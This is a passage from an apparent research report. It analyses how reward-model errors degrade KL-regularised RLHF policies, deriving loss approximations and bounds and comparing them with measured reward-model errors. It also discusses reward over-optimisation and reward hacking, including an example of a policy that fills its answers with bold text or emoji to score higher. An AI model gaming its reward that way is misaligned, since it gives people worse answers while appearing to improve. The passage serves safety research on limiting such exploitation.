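Q = Var(e)/(2β), with the variance taken under π*.

With many prompts, Q uses the variance within each prompt, averaged over prompts. An evaluator who pools all the responses and computes a single variance will also count the harmless per-prompt constants. Suppose these constants have standard deviation 1 across prompts and the errors within each prompt have standard deviation 0.1. The pooled variance is then 1.01 instead of 0.01, so the estimate is 101 times the correct value.

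*Minimaxity and Efficiency in Exponential Family Regression* (2025) proves a general result about KL divergence. Applied to these policies, it implies that the loss is exactly Var_t(e)/(2β) for some t between 0 and 1. Q has the same form, so it can be wrong only if the variance changes along the path. If e is normally distributed under π*, the variance is the same at every t, and Q is exact however large e is.

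Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, also use the variance under an intermediate policy, but without the factor of one half. They present this as an equality in the main text, but it is only an upper bound, and for a normally distributed error it is twice the true loss. The bound is still enough to work out how much data a learner needs, which is their purpose. The mean squared error of a fitted reward typically shrinks like one over the number of samples, and so does a loss that is quadratic in the error. Zhao and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to bring the loss below a small ε therefore grows like 1/ε. Earlier analyses bounded the loss by the size of the error instead of its square, so they required a number that grows like 1/ε².

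### A radius measured in units of β

As a log-sum-exp function, φ satisfies the generalised self-concordance condition with

R = (range of e)/β,

where the range is the gap between the largest and smallest values of e for a prompt.

The bounds from that condition guarantee that the loss is within 10 per cent of Q for R up to 0.142. At β = 0.1, the guarantee covers reward errors with a range of up to 0.014. To meet this limit on a reward scale from 0 to 1, the reward model would have to score every possible response to within 0.007, apart from a constant offset for each prompt.

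Zhao and colleagues' analysis relies on a much weaker condition, that no reward error exceeds β. The errors can then span a range of 2β, so R can be 2, and the guarantee allows a loss anywhere from 0.30Q to 4.2Q. These bounds are tight enough to establish how the loss shrinks with more data, but too wide to estimate a particular model's loss.

Using the range in R, rather than another measure of size, matters. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) quotes a self-concordance constant of √6 for log-sum-exp, but measures the error by its Euclidean length. If a reward model is too high by δ on some of a million responses and too low by δ on the rest, the Euclidean length of the error is 1,000δ and its range is 2δ. Using the Euclidean length with the √6 constant would give a radius about 1,200 times smaller.

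The radius of 0.142β cannot be enlarged for every error, because the ratio of loss to Q is almost exactly the upper bound when the reward model overestimates only a few very improbable responses. For some other errors, Q stays accurate over a much larger range. If e is equally likely to be +c or −c under π*, Q is within 10 per cent of the loss until the range of e reaches 0.94β.

### Three errors with two values

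The loss is easy to calculate when e takes only two values. Suppose the reward model overestimates a group of responses by c relative to the rest, and the group has total probability p under π*. Its probability under π̂ is

p̂ = p exp(c/β)/(1 − p + p exp(c/β)),

and the loss is β[p̂ ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))]. The quadratic estimate is Q = p(1 − p)c²/(2β), and Q̂ replaces p with p̂.

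| Reward error | R | Exact loss | Q | Q̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10β on half of the probability, −10β on the other half | 20 | 0.69β | 50β | 0.0000004β |
| +β on responses with probability 0.0001 | 1 | 0.00010β | 0.00005β | 0.00014β |
| +10β on responses with probability 0.0001 | 10 | 5.7β | 0.005β | 10.7β |

With the even split, Q is 72 times too high. The proxy's policy almost never samples from the underrated half, but this loses at most β ln 2 because the policy still samples the other half in the right proportions. Beyond that point, a larger error adds almost no loss, while Q keeps growing with the square of the error.

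The small overestimate on rare responses gives a loss of twice Q. The upper bound at R = 1 is also twice Q, so this case nearly attains it.

With the overestimate of 10β, the loss is more than 1,100 times Q. The overrated responses make up one in 10,000 responses under π* and 69 per cent under π̂. If the reward model had underestimated them by 10β instead, the policy would have almost stopped producing them, and the loss would have been 0.0001β, a fiftieth of Q.

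A KL-penalised policy loses little if it produces a rare response too seldom, but can lose a lot if it produces one too often. In the budget problem, undervaluing a minor good did the most harm. The two differ because the loss here is the divergence of the chosen policy from the best one, whereas in the budget problem it was the divergence of the true weights from the assumed ones.

### Why the variance under π* misses rare responses

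When π* gives the overrated responses a probability of 0.0001, they contribute only 0.01β² to the variance, even though each has an error of 10β. An evaluator who samples 1,000 responses from π* has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no overrated ones, and would then estimate a variance of zero. Training on the proxy shifts probability towards the overrated responses, which raises the variance to about 21β² under π̂.

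The same change appears in the true objective's curvature with respect to p, which is β/(p(1 − p)). This is about 10,000β at p = 0.0001 but only 4β at p = 0.5. Q holds the curvature at its high initial value, so under Q the policy stops almost at once, but the true curvature falls as the policy moves.

The curvature is never below 4β, so by strong concavity the loss is at most c²/(8β) for an error of any size. In the last example this bound is 12.5β, about twice the true loss. For the small overestimate it is 0.125β, or 1,250 times the true loss, because the bound uses the curvature at an even split and the policy in that example is not evenly split.

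Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the loss that are quadratic in the error of the policy's parameters, with the same constants for every policy they allow. Their proof uses a formula for the loss's curvature that is exact only at the optimum, but the bounds still hold when the model's scores are linear in its parameters. The constants depend on the least probable responses. If a policy class with linear scores includes the π* and π̂ of the last example, the upper bound is at least 10,000 times Q, or 50β. Han and colleagues use their bounds to decide which comparisons are worth paying people to label, but bounds like these are of little use for estimating the loss.

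Measuring the variance under π̂ accounts for the rare responses, since the trained policy produces them often. Q̂ comes within a factor of two in the last example. But it fails badly for the even split, because π̂ almost never produces the underrated half and the remaining responses all have the same error. Zhao and colleagues' learning algorithm partly addresses this problem by collecting data in two stages. It first fits a reward model to ratings of responses from π₀, then trains an intermediate policy on that model and collects ratings of that policy's responses. It fits the final reward model to both sets of ratings, which cover the kinds of response that the first model overrated.

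The problem gets worse if the error has a long upper tail. Suppose that under π* the reward error is exponentially distributed with mean s, so that large overestimates become steadily rarer but have no upper limit. Then Q = s²/(2β), while the exact loss, in units of β, is

u/(1 − u) + ln(1 − u), with u = s/β.

At s = 0.5β the loss is 2.5 times Q, and at s = 0.9β it is 17 times Q. Once s reaches β, the normalising sum for π̂ is infinite and the proxy has no optimum. With a tail heavier than exponential, this happens at every β, even if the variance and therefore Q are finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty doesn't mitigate heavy-tailed reward errors. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a limit on response length can produce finitely many responses, so π̂ always exists, but the most overrated responses may still dominate it.

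Reducing β makes rare errors more dangerous. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, so that π* = π₀ at every β, and the reward model overestimates by 1 the reward of a set of responses with total probability 0.0001 under π₀. The loss is 0.0001 at β = 1 and 0.57 at β = 0.1. It grows about 5,700 times, while Q grows only tenfold. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes this effect for a reward that mixes true quality with a spurious feature. The spurious feature multiplies each response's weight by an exponential factor, which can dominate the policy as the penalty shrinks. Gans suggests a larger penalty weight as a precaution.

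### If welfare is reward alone

All of these losses count the KL penalty as part of welfare. In the last row of the table, if the overrated responses are truly as good as the others, the expected true reward doesn't change, and the whole loss of 5.7β is extra penalty. If they are worse by 5β, the same total consists of 3.4β of lost reward and 2.3β of extra penalty.

Counting the penalty as part of welfare may be reasonable if staying close to π₀ has value in itself, for instance because people have already tested that model. But developers also use the penalty to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a policy that fills its answers with bold text or emoji to score higher on a learned reward. The need to prevent this would disappear with a perfect reward model, so it doesn't justify counting the penalty.

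If welfare is the true reward alone, π* is not its maximiser, and the first-order term in the loss returns. When a small error e changes the policy, the expected true reward changes by approximately

Cov(r, e)/β, with the covariance taken under π*.

The change in expected true reward is proportional to the error and can have either sign. Suppose there are two responses, the better one has a true reward higher by β, and the optimal policy π* gives each a probability of one half. If the reward model underestimates the better response by 0.1β, the trained policy chooses it with probability 0.475. Expected true reward falls by 0.025β, but the penalised objective falls by only 0.00125β, because the policy also moves closer to the reference policy π₀. Reducing the error tenfold cuts the loss in true reward tenfold and the loss in the penalised objective a hundredfold. If the reward model overestimates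 the better response by 0.1β, expected true reward rises by 0.025β, but the penalised objective again falls by 0.00125β.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) keeps the two quantities apart, and notes that developers often want to match the penalised optimum but care only about the unpenalised result. It connects them through the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to √(KL/2). Together these facts give

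change in expected true reward ≤ (range of r) × √(loss/(2β)).

In the two-response example, the right side is 0.025β, almost equal to the actual change. A designer can therefore turn a guarantee about the penalised loss into one about true reward, but the new guarantee is linear in the error because of the square root.

The comparison also depends on which policy we treat as ideal. Aminian and colleagues mainly measure regret against a policy that always gives a response with the highest true reward, although they say their results extend to a comparison with π*. In the two-response example, π* falls short of that ideal by 0.5β, 20 times the loss from the reward error. The penalty causes this shortfall, so a better reward model wouldn't remove it.

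### If training stops short of the optimum

Using Q also means assuming that training reaches π̂. Zhao and colleagues make the same assumption by giving the learner an oracle that returns the best policy for any reward model. Real training takes a limited number of steps with sampled responses, and it may end at a different policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* mentions that some developers also adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. In that case, π* and the loss have to be calculated with the final β.

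The exact formula still works, because β KL(π‖π*) is the loss of any policy π, trained or not. We can also assign an implied reward error to the policy that training actually produced:

e(y) = β ln(π(y)/π*(y)), plus any constant for the prompt.

The policy π is the exact optimum for a reward with this error, so every result above holds with the implied error in place of the reward model's. Direct Preference Optimization, the method that Han and colleagues study, similarly treats β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the policy's implied reward and fits it to people's choices without a separate reward model.

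Stopping early can increase or reduce the loss. A policy that has not moved from π₀ has an implied error of −r, so its loss is the entire gain that training on the correct reward would have produced. But suppose all responses are equally good, so that training starts at π*, and the reward model overestimates by 10β a set of responses with total probability 0.0001. If training raises their log-odds only half as far as the proxy's optimum requires, the policy will produce them 1.5 per cent of the time, and the loss will be 0.058β, about 1 per cent of the loss at the optimum. Training might not raise them even that far, since it can't reinforce an overestimated response until the policy samples one, and 1,000 samples from the starting policy have only a 10 per cent chance of including one. A developer who observes a small loss after a short training run therefore can't assume that a longer run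 with the same reward model and the same β will also have a small loss.

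## How the guaranteed radius compares with measured reward-model errors

For a policy trained with a KL penalty, the 10 per cent guarantee ends at R = 0.142, where R is the range of the reward error for a prompt, divided by the penalty weight β. Studies of reward models usually report how often the models rank the right response first, how well their predicted probabilities match observed ones, and how much similar models disagree. They don't usually report the range of the error, but each of these figures can be converted into a rough estimate of the error's size.

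### What the scores mean

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a layer that outputs the score instead of the next word. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which response is better, and adjust the model until its scores predict their answers. In some datasets, another language model or an automatic check chooses the better response instead of people.

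The Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, explain, developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the average of ln(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) over the recorded pairs. Solving the formula for the difference in scores gives

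r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that people prefer A. This is the log-odds of the choice. A difference of 1.10 means that 75 per cent of people prefer A, and a difference of 2.20 means that 90 per cent do. The formula leaves the overall level of the scores free, which does no harm to the policy.

Suppose 75 per cent of people prefer A and the reward model's scores imply 90 per cent. Its error on the difference is ln 9 − ln 3 = 1.10, so the range of e for that prompt is at least 1.10. At β = 0.05, R is at least 22, about 150 times the radius.

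To stay inside the radius at β = 0.05, the reward model can be wrong by at most 0.0071 on any reward difference. If people are evenly split between two responses, the model must predict that between 49.82 and 50.18 per cent prefer the first. Checking this for a single pair would take about 79,000 comparisons just to reduce the standard error to 0.18 percentage points, which is more than the roughly 62,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback, a dataset that researchers use to train entire reward models.

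These conversions assume that the developer does not rescale the scores. Halving every score before training the policy halves the errors, so R halves too unless the developer reduces β.

They also take the log-odds of people's choices as the true reward, which is questionable when people want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if preferences depend on something the learner can't observe, the fitted scores rank responses by their average probability of winning a comparison, not by expected utility. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) recounts the result and notes that it determines only the order of the scores. Suppose 80 per cent of people gain 1 unit of utility from response A rather than response B, and the other 20 per cent lose 10. On average, people lose 1.2 units. If each person's choices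 follow the Bradley-Terry formula, A still wins 58 per cent of comparisons, and its fitted score is 0.34 higher than B's. The error in the difference is 1.54, and more data of the same kind won't reduce it.

### What benchmarks, calibration and disagreement imply

Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In five of the six categories, a model passes if it scores the one correct response above three wrong ones, so random scores would pass 25 per cent of the time. The best model averaged 84.1 per cent. It reached 98.4 per cent at spotting off-topic answers, 77.6 per cent in mathematics and 66.3 per cent on instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

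When a reward model scores a wrong response above the right one, its error on the difference between them must exceed the true difference. Here the true difference is the log-odds that people would choose the correct response. It is unknown for the instruction-following prompts, because Malik and colleagues checked those responses with a program instead of asking people to choose between them. If 75 per cent of people would choose the correct response, every failure implies an error above 1.10. The best model failed on about a third of the 160 prompts in that category. A pass puts no limit on the error, because a model can rank two responses correctly and still exaggerate the difference between them.

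Calibration studies usually report expected calibration error, which sorts predicted probabilities into bins and averages the gaps between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of adding uncertainty estimates to reward models, using base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three training sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. It found calibration errors mostly below 0.1 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports errors on the same benchmark of 26.7 per cent for a baseline with 32 billion parameters, 10.6 per cent for a trained reward model, and 5.2 per cent for an improved version. These last three figures concern the model's confidence in sorting responses into bad, normal and good, so they are only a guide to errors in score differences.

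We can convert a pairwise calibration error into a minimum reward error. The log-odds rise by at least 4 per unit of probability, so if a probability is off by q, the log-odds are off by at least 4q. Averaging within a bin can only hide errors, so if the benchmark's labels represent people's choices, the mean error on a reward difference is at least four times the calibration error, apart from sampling noise. At β = 0.05, the radius would require a calibration error of at most 0.0018. When tuning its models, *RewardUQ* accepts calibration errors up to 0.05.

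However, a low calibration error doesn't establish that the reward error is small. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50 per cent for every pair. *RewardUQ* counts each pair in both orders, as "A beats B" and as "B beats A", so the model is right 50 per cent of the time. Its calibration error is zero, even though its scores contain no information about quality and its reward error is −r.

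In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2 by converting each model's scores for four responses into probabilities that each response was the best. Calibration and accuracy were strongly but not perfectly correlated. The correlation was weakest in mathematics and precise instruction following, perhaps because a small slip there makes the whole answer wrong. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of poor calibration on the trained language model to future work, so these figures don't measure welfare loss.

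A third kind of evidence comes from training several reward models on the same data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) partly trained a 2-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 preference pairs, then froze it and trained ten separate output layers. The variance of the ten scores for the same response averaged more than 4 in each of four RewardBench categories. Part of that variance could come from harmless shifts in the overall level of a layer's scores, but the layers also disagreed substantially about the difference in score between two responses.

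Banerjee and colleagues plot this second disagreement without giving its average. If a layer's deviations on two responses are independent, their variances add up to 8, so a typical error in the difference is about 2.8. Averaging the ten layers reduces this to about 0.9. But these figures omit any error common to all ten layers, which share their data and almost all of their parameters.

### The comparison with the radius

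The penalty weights in published experiments differ by up to a factor of 100. Malik and colleagues set the weight β to 0.05 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and repeated some runs at 0.0325. *RewardUQ* tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for Direct Preference Optimization and selected 0.01, but it evaluated the implied reward, not the resulting policy. Banerjee and colleagues used a weight of 1 in their standard PPO runs.

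In the table, an asterisk marks a value that depends on an assumption or conversion described above, or a β taken from a different study.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Error on a reward difference | β | R | R ÷ 0.142 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failure on RewardBench 2, with 75 per cent of people preferring the right response | Single pair | above 1.10* | 0.05 | above 22 | above 155 |
| Ordinal reward model, baseline | Average | at least 1.07* | 0.05* | 21 | 151 |
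| Ordinal reward model, improved version | Average | at least 0.21* | 0.05* | 4.1 | 29 |
| *RewardUQ*, a model at the limit accepted in tuning | Average | at least 0.20* | 0.01 | 20 | 141 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, one output layer | Typical pair | 2.8* | 1 | 2.8 | 20 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, average of ten layers | Typical pair | 0.9* | 1 | 0.9 | 6 |

None of these studies measured the worst case, which R requires. The range over all responses to a prompt would usually be larger than a typical error on one pair. For example, if the errors of the ten-layer average are normally distributed, their range over 1,000 responses is about 4.1, which raises the last ratio from 6 to 29.

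The conclusion that current reward models are outside the radius therefore doesn't depend on any single conversion. Even if the last row overstates the typical error by a factor of five, the true error is still slightly outside. A developer could bring the error inside the radius by raising β, but an error of 1.10 would need β = 7.7. There would be little point in training at that weight, because it would make a response that 90 per cent of people prefer only a third more likely relative to its rival.

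### Large errors that do little harm

A large R means only that the guarantee no longer applies. As in the earlier examples of two-valued errors, the loss also depends on how much of the probability under π* the error affects. At β = 0.05, an overestimate of 1.10 causes a loss of only 0.035 if it affects half of the probability, although Q is 3.0. If it affects one response in 10,000, the loss is 0.46 and Q is 0.0012.

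Errors can also partly cancel. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed over the reference policy's responses with standard deviation 2, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. These errors are unbounded, so R is infinite. Yet expected true reward rises exactly as much as with a perfect reward model, because responses with positive errors are no worse on average than the others. The only harm is that the errors push the policy farther from its reference, and the extra penalty for this reduces the gain in the penalised objective by a quarter, whatever β is.

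The PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues are the clearest evidence that imperfect reward models can help. The researchers started with a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills, and trained it with 17 different reward models. Among the reward models that suited the starting policy, those that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% on RewardBench 2 all led to similar results, close to the 60.3 of a model trained by Direct Preference Optimization. By the conversion above, the reward models at both ends of that range had errors far outside the guaranteed radius.

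This evidence is limited because Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate version of each policy. A developer can also pick the best version by testing several against reliable scores, but without such tests may keep training the policy after its true quality has begun to fall.

Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 small policies on the average score from ten reward-model output layers, then used a larger reward model to compare them with the reference policy. Of the 80, 29 per cent were worse than the reference. When the penalty for each response was proportional to the variance of its scores, only 5 per cent were worse, and the average quality hardly changed. Part of this improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall. The variances averaged more than 4 on the benchmark, so the second method probably penalised responses several times as heavily as the first, whose penalty weight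 was 1.

Their other experiments used a language model that gave each response a range of plausible ratings. The policy trained on a random rating from the range, and the midpoint counted as the truth, so the errors were noise with no systematic bias for the policy to exploit. Still, between 18 and 48 per cent of the standard policies were worse than the reference.

### When the errors grow with training

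In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiments on what happens after the first improvement. They replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. Because they could compute every policy's gold score, they could see when raising the proxy score stopped raising the gold score.

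*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the pattern: the gold score rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and then falls. The square root has a simple explanation. When a policy first moves toward responses with high proxy scores, its true reward rises in proportion to the size of the move, while the divergence rises with its square. The gain is approximately

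ρ s √(2 KL),

where s is the standard deviation of true reward under the starting policy and ρ is its correlation with the proxy. A proxy with a correlation of 0.7 therefore gives 70 per cent of the early improvement that a perfect reward model would give for the same divergence. This is why even a poor reward model helps at first.

If true rewards and proxy scores were jointly normal, the formula would hold at any divergence and the gold score would never fall. The fall means a high proxy score becomes a worse sign of quality as the policy moves towards responses that were rare under the starting policy. Samples from the starting policy mostly miss these responses.

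Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. In their setting, the penalty could therefore help only by keeping the policy from moving too far from its starting point.

The pattern isn't specific to separate reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds it for methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, with a language model's judgments in place of the gold score. The curve that Gao and colleagues had proposed also fits these results:

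d(c₁ − c₂ ln d), with d = √KL,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants estimated from the data. If the curve holds far enough out, the whole gain has disappeared by the time the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Correcting for the policies' tendency to write longer answers changed the trade-off but didn't cure over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

Malik and colleagues found that some reward models with high benchmark scores led to much worse policies after PPO, either because they came from a different base model than the policy or because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The mismatch in base models had the larger effect, and lowering β to 0.0325 didn't remove the gap. But when the reward model only chose the best of 16 responses from a fixed policy, benchmark scores predicted results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models.

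The amount of optimisation may explain much of this difference. Choosing the best of 16 responses can make a given response at most 16 times as likely. At the optimum for β = 0.05, an error of 1.10 in a response's favour multiplies its probability relative to a correctly scored response by 3.5 billion. Real PPO runs stop long before reaching that optimum, but they can still move a policy towards responses unlike any in the benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among the top models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

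Using several reward models helps only if they make different mistakes. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), earlier experiments showed that combining their scores cautiously can substantially reduce over-optimisation, especially when the training labels are noisy. But models trained from different random starting points may overrate the same responses once a policy learns to produce them. Low variance among the scores from the ten output layers in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment would therefore be weak evidence that a new kind of response deserves its score.

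Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much broader conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can predict the point at which optimising a proxy becomes harmful. Their paper contains no measurements, and they assume that nobody has characterised the gap between proxy and goal mathematically. A guaranteed radius would do so, but only for errors far smaller than those of any reward model in the table. They are right that developers can't currently find the turning point from benchmark scores. But the turning point isn't necessarily close. Malik and colleagues' policies improved by about six points with reward models that failed up to half of the benchmark.

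## What can be claimed when the error exceeds the radius

When the error is outside the guaranteed radius, a designer can't promise that Q is accurate but may still have grounds for a weaker claim. For example, the ln cosh objective U(x) = −ln cosh(10x)/100 with a linear error of slope a = 0.09 has a normalised error h of 0.69, and the guarantee ends at ½. Q is 0.0041, about half the exact loss of 0.0083.

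### A ceiling on the loss

An upper bound needs the fewest assumptions. The curvature of U is at least 0.19 between the two optima, so strong concavity limits the loss to 0.0081/(2 × 0.19) = 0.0213. The value-error argument gives a tighter bound here, e(x̂) − e(x*) = 0.09 × 0.147 = 0.0132. A designer who doesn't know x* has to replace this difference with 2δ, or with the range of the error over every outcome that might be x*.

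A designer can use whichever bound is lower. The first requires establishing m, and the second requires limiting the error at untried outcomes.

### Adding the third-order term

If ĥ is between 0.2 and 3/8, the third-order theorem applies but no longer guarantees 10 per cent accuracy. Spokoiny's Theorem 3.7 improves the estimate in this range. After swapping U and V as before, and writing u = Ĥ⁻¹a, it gives

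loss = Q̂ − (1/6)D³U(x̂)[u,u,u] + remainder,

where the remainder is at most

(N/24 + 52M̂²/243) α̂⁴

in size. N bounds the fourth derivative of U in curvature-weighted units over the same neighbourhood as M̂. Dividing by Q̂ = α̂²/2 gives a relative error of at most Nα̂²/12 + 0.43ĥ². Spokoiny shows that neither constant can be lowered while the other stays fixed.

The correction helps when U(x) = x − exp(x) and a = 0.3. Here x̂ = 0.262, the curvature is 1.3 and ĥ = 0.31, so the earlier theorem allows an error of up to 16 per cent. Adding the third-order term, 0.0027, to Q̂ = 0.0346 gives 0.0373. The exact loss is 0.0376. With N = 1.05, the new theorem limits the error of the corrected estimate to 4.8 per cent of Q̂.

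For the ln cosh objective with a = 0.09, the correction makes the estimate worse. At x̂ the curvature is 0.19 and the third derivative is 3.42, so Q̂ is 0.0213 and the correction is −0.0606. The corrected estimate is −0.039, but a loss can't be negative. The theorem excludes this case because ĥ is above 8. Expanding around x* doesn't help either, because the third derivative is zero there, so the estimate stays at 0.0041.

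The correction also requires more information about true welfare, namely N and a third derivative. If each welfare measurement can be off by 0.01, estimating the third derivative from outcomes 0.1 apart can give an error of 30, whereas the true value in the first example has size 1.3.

### Following the optimum numerically

The path formula gives the exact loss for errors of any size, provided we can follow the optimum x_t as the error is switched on. For the ln cosh objective, x_t satisfies tanh(10x_t) = 0.9t. A program starts at x_0 = 0, raises t a little, corrects x with Newton's method and records the curvature:

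| Stage t | Optimum x_t | Curvature of U | Integrand ta²/curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.949 | 0.0021 |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.798 | 0.0051 |
| 0.75 | 0.082 | 0.544 | 0.0112 |
| 1 | 0.147 | 0.190 | 0.0426 |

The area under straight lines joining the last column's values is 0.0099, which is 19 per cent too high. This is only an estimate, because the program hasn't checked what happens between the stages.

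To turn it into a certificate, we need bounds on the curvature throughout each step. Here the curvature falls steadily as x moves away from zero, so its values at the two ends of a step are enough. The higher value in every step gives a lower bound on the loss, and the lower value gives an upper bound. With four steps, the bounds are 0.0059 and 0.0129. With 100 steps, they narrow to 0.00816 and 0.00845.

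When the path isn't known in advance, the program must also prove that the optimum stays in the region it is searching. Duff and Lee (2024), in *Certified homotopy tracking using the Krawczyk method*, test this with interval arithmetic. The program picks a box of outcomes and a range of t, then encloses every point that a Newton-type step from the box could reach for any t in the range. If all these points lie inside the box, the box contains a solution for every t in the range. If the curvature also varies little enough across the box, there is only one solution for each t.

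For the first step above, take the box with x between −0.03 and 0.03 and t between 0 and 0.25. A Newton step from zero lands between 0 and 0.0225. The curvature in the box is between 0.915 and 1, which can shift the landing point by at most 0.085 × 0.03, or about 0.0025. Every landing point is therefore between about −0.0025 and 0.025, inside the box. This step contributes between 0.000253 and 0.000277 to the loss.

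If the test fails, the program shrinks the box and the step and tries again. *A priori bounds for certified Krawczyk homotopy tracking* (Lee, 2025) derives a safe step length in advance, which avoids repeated attempts. For a linear error, the safe step length is proportional to the size of the box divided by the speed at which the optimum moves. In the example this speed rises from 0.09 to 0.47, so with boxes of equal size the last steps must be about a fifth as long as the first. If a were 0.11, the optimum would disappear at t = 0.91, and the program could not continue past that point or issue a certificate.

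Duff and Lee point out that checking only the final answer isn't enough. On an objective with two hills, a program can jump from one hill to the other, and the final check would still confirm a local optimum, but one that the path never reaches. Rounding also matters. Their analysis assumes exact arithmetic, while *Validated Numerics for Algebraic Path Tracking* (2024) accounts for what a real interval-arithmetic library provides.

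All of this requires a formula for U, or at least proven bounds on its curvature. A designer who has the formula and knows that U is concave can often enclose x* and x̂ directly and subtract the two values of U. Following the path is more useful when the designer can bound the curvature but can't evaluate U.

### Restricting what the agent may choose

A designer who knows m and M only in some region can restrict the agent to that region. The total loss is then the welfare given up because the region excludes x* plus the welfare the agent loses by choosing badly inside the region.

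Suppose a = 0.11 in the ln cosh example, so that the unrestricted agent increases x forever. The designer limits x to between 0.05 and 0.15, a range that people have already tried. The agent goes to 0.15 and loses 0.0086, of which 0.0012 comes from excluding x* = 0 and 0.0074 from the wrong objective. The designer can use the value-error argument inside the region to bound the loss from the wrong objective at 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.011. To bound the loss from excluding x*, the designer needs to know something about welfare outside the region, such as how far away x* could be and how steeply welfare rises towards it.

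Because of this difficulty, research on AI agents often compares the trained policy with a familiar one instead of the best one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy reward has a known correlation ρ with true reward over the behaviour of a base policy π₀. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward that weakens as the trained policy π moves away from π₀, as measured by the χ² divergence. For a single response, this divergence is the variance of π(y)/π₀(y) when y is sampled from π₀.

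Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the worst true reward consistent with the same correlation. If training raises the proxy reward by P standard deviations, true reward changes by at least

ρP − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − P²)

of its own standard deviations. The second term covers the part of true reward that the proxy doesn't track, which in the worst case falls as fast as the move allows. Liu and colleagues' bound is never lower than Laidlaw and colleagues', but the two become positive at the same point, when P² exceeds (1 − ρ²)χ².

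For example, suppose proxy scores are normally distributed with ρ = 0.7, and the agent returns the highest-scoring of N responses. With N = 8, P is 1.42 and χ² is 3.27, so true reward must rise by at least 0.20 standard deviations. With N = 16, P rises to 1.77 but χ² more than doubles to 7.26, and true reward could fall by as much as 0.22 standard deviations. The largest N that guarantees an improvement is 11.

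An evaluator can estimate ρ from ordinary samples of the base policy's behaviour, which makes this guarantee more practical than one based on the range of the error. Its main limitation is that it does not cover outcomes the base policy never produces, where Liu and colleagues note that the true reward can be arbitrarily bad. A limit on KL divergence is also weaker than a limit on χ², since it allows a policy to make a few rare responses much more likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that such a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no gain in true utility when the reward error is heavy-tailed, although the reward models tested in that paper appeared to have light tails.

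In tasks with many steps, the restriction has to apply to the states the agent reaches as well as its actions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a simulated insulin controller on a proxy that prioritised reducing the cost of insulin. Their base policy scored −72.6 (in thousands) on true reward, and training without restriction scored −599. Penalising changes from the base policy's actions scored −73.4, while penalising changes in both the states reached and the actions taken scored −47.6. The last two scores use the best penalty weight for each method, which a designer who can't measure true reward might not find.

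### Reducing the error where welfare is flattest

Reducing part of the error is sometimes easier than proving more about the rest. Q divides each squared slope by the curvature in its direction, so effort should go mainly to the flat directions. Suppose welfare has curvature 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the error's slope in each direction falls as one over the square root of the number of measurements taken there. If the slopes start out equally uncertain, Q is lowest when the designer takes ten times as many measurements in the flat direction. Q is then 40 per cent lower than if the same total number of measurements were split evenly.

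The case for flat directions is even stronger when the aim is to get back inside the radius, because the square of the curvature is in the denominator of h. But the designer has to know which directions are flat, and small experiments give poor estimates of small curvatures.

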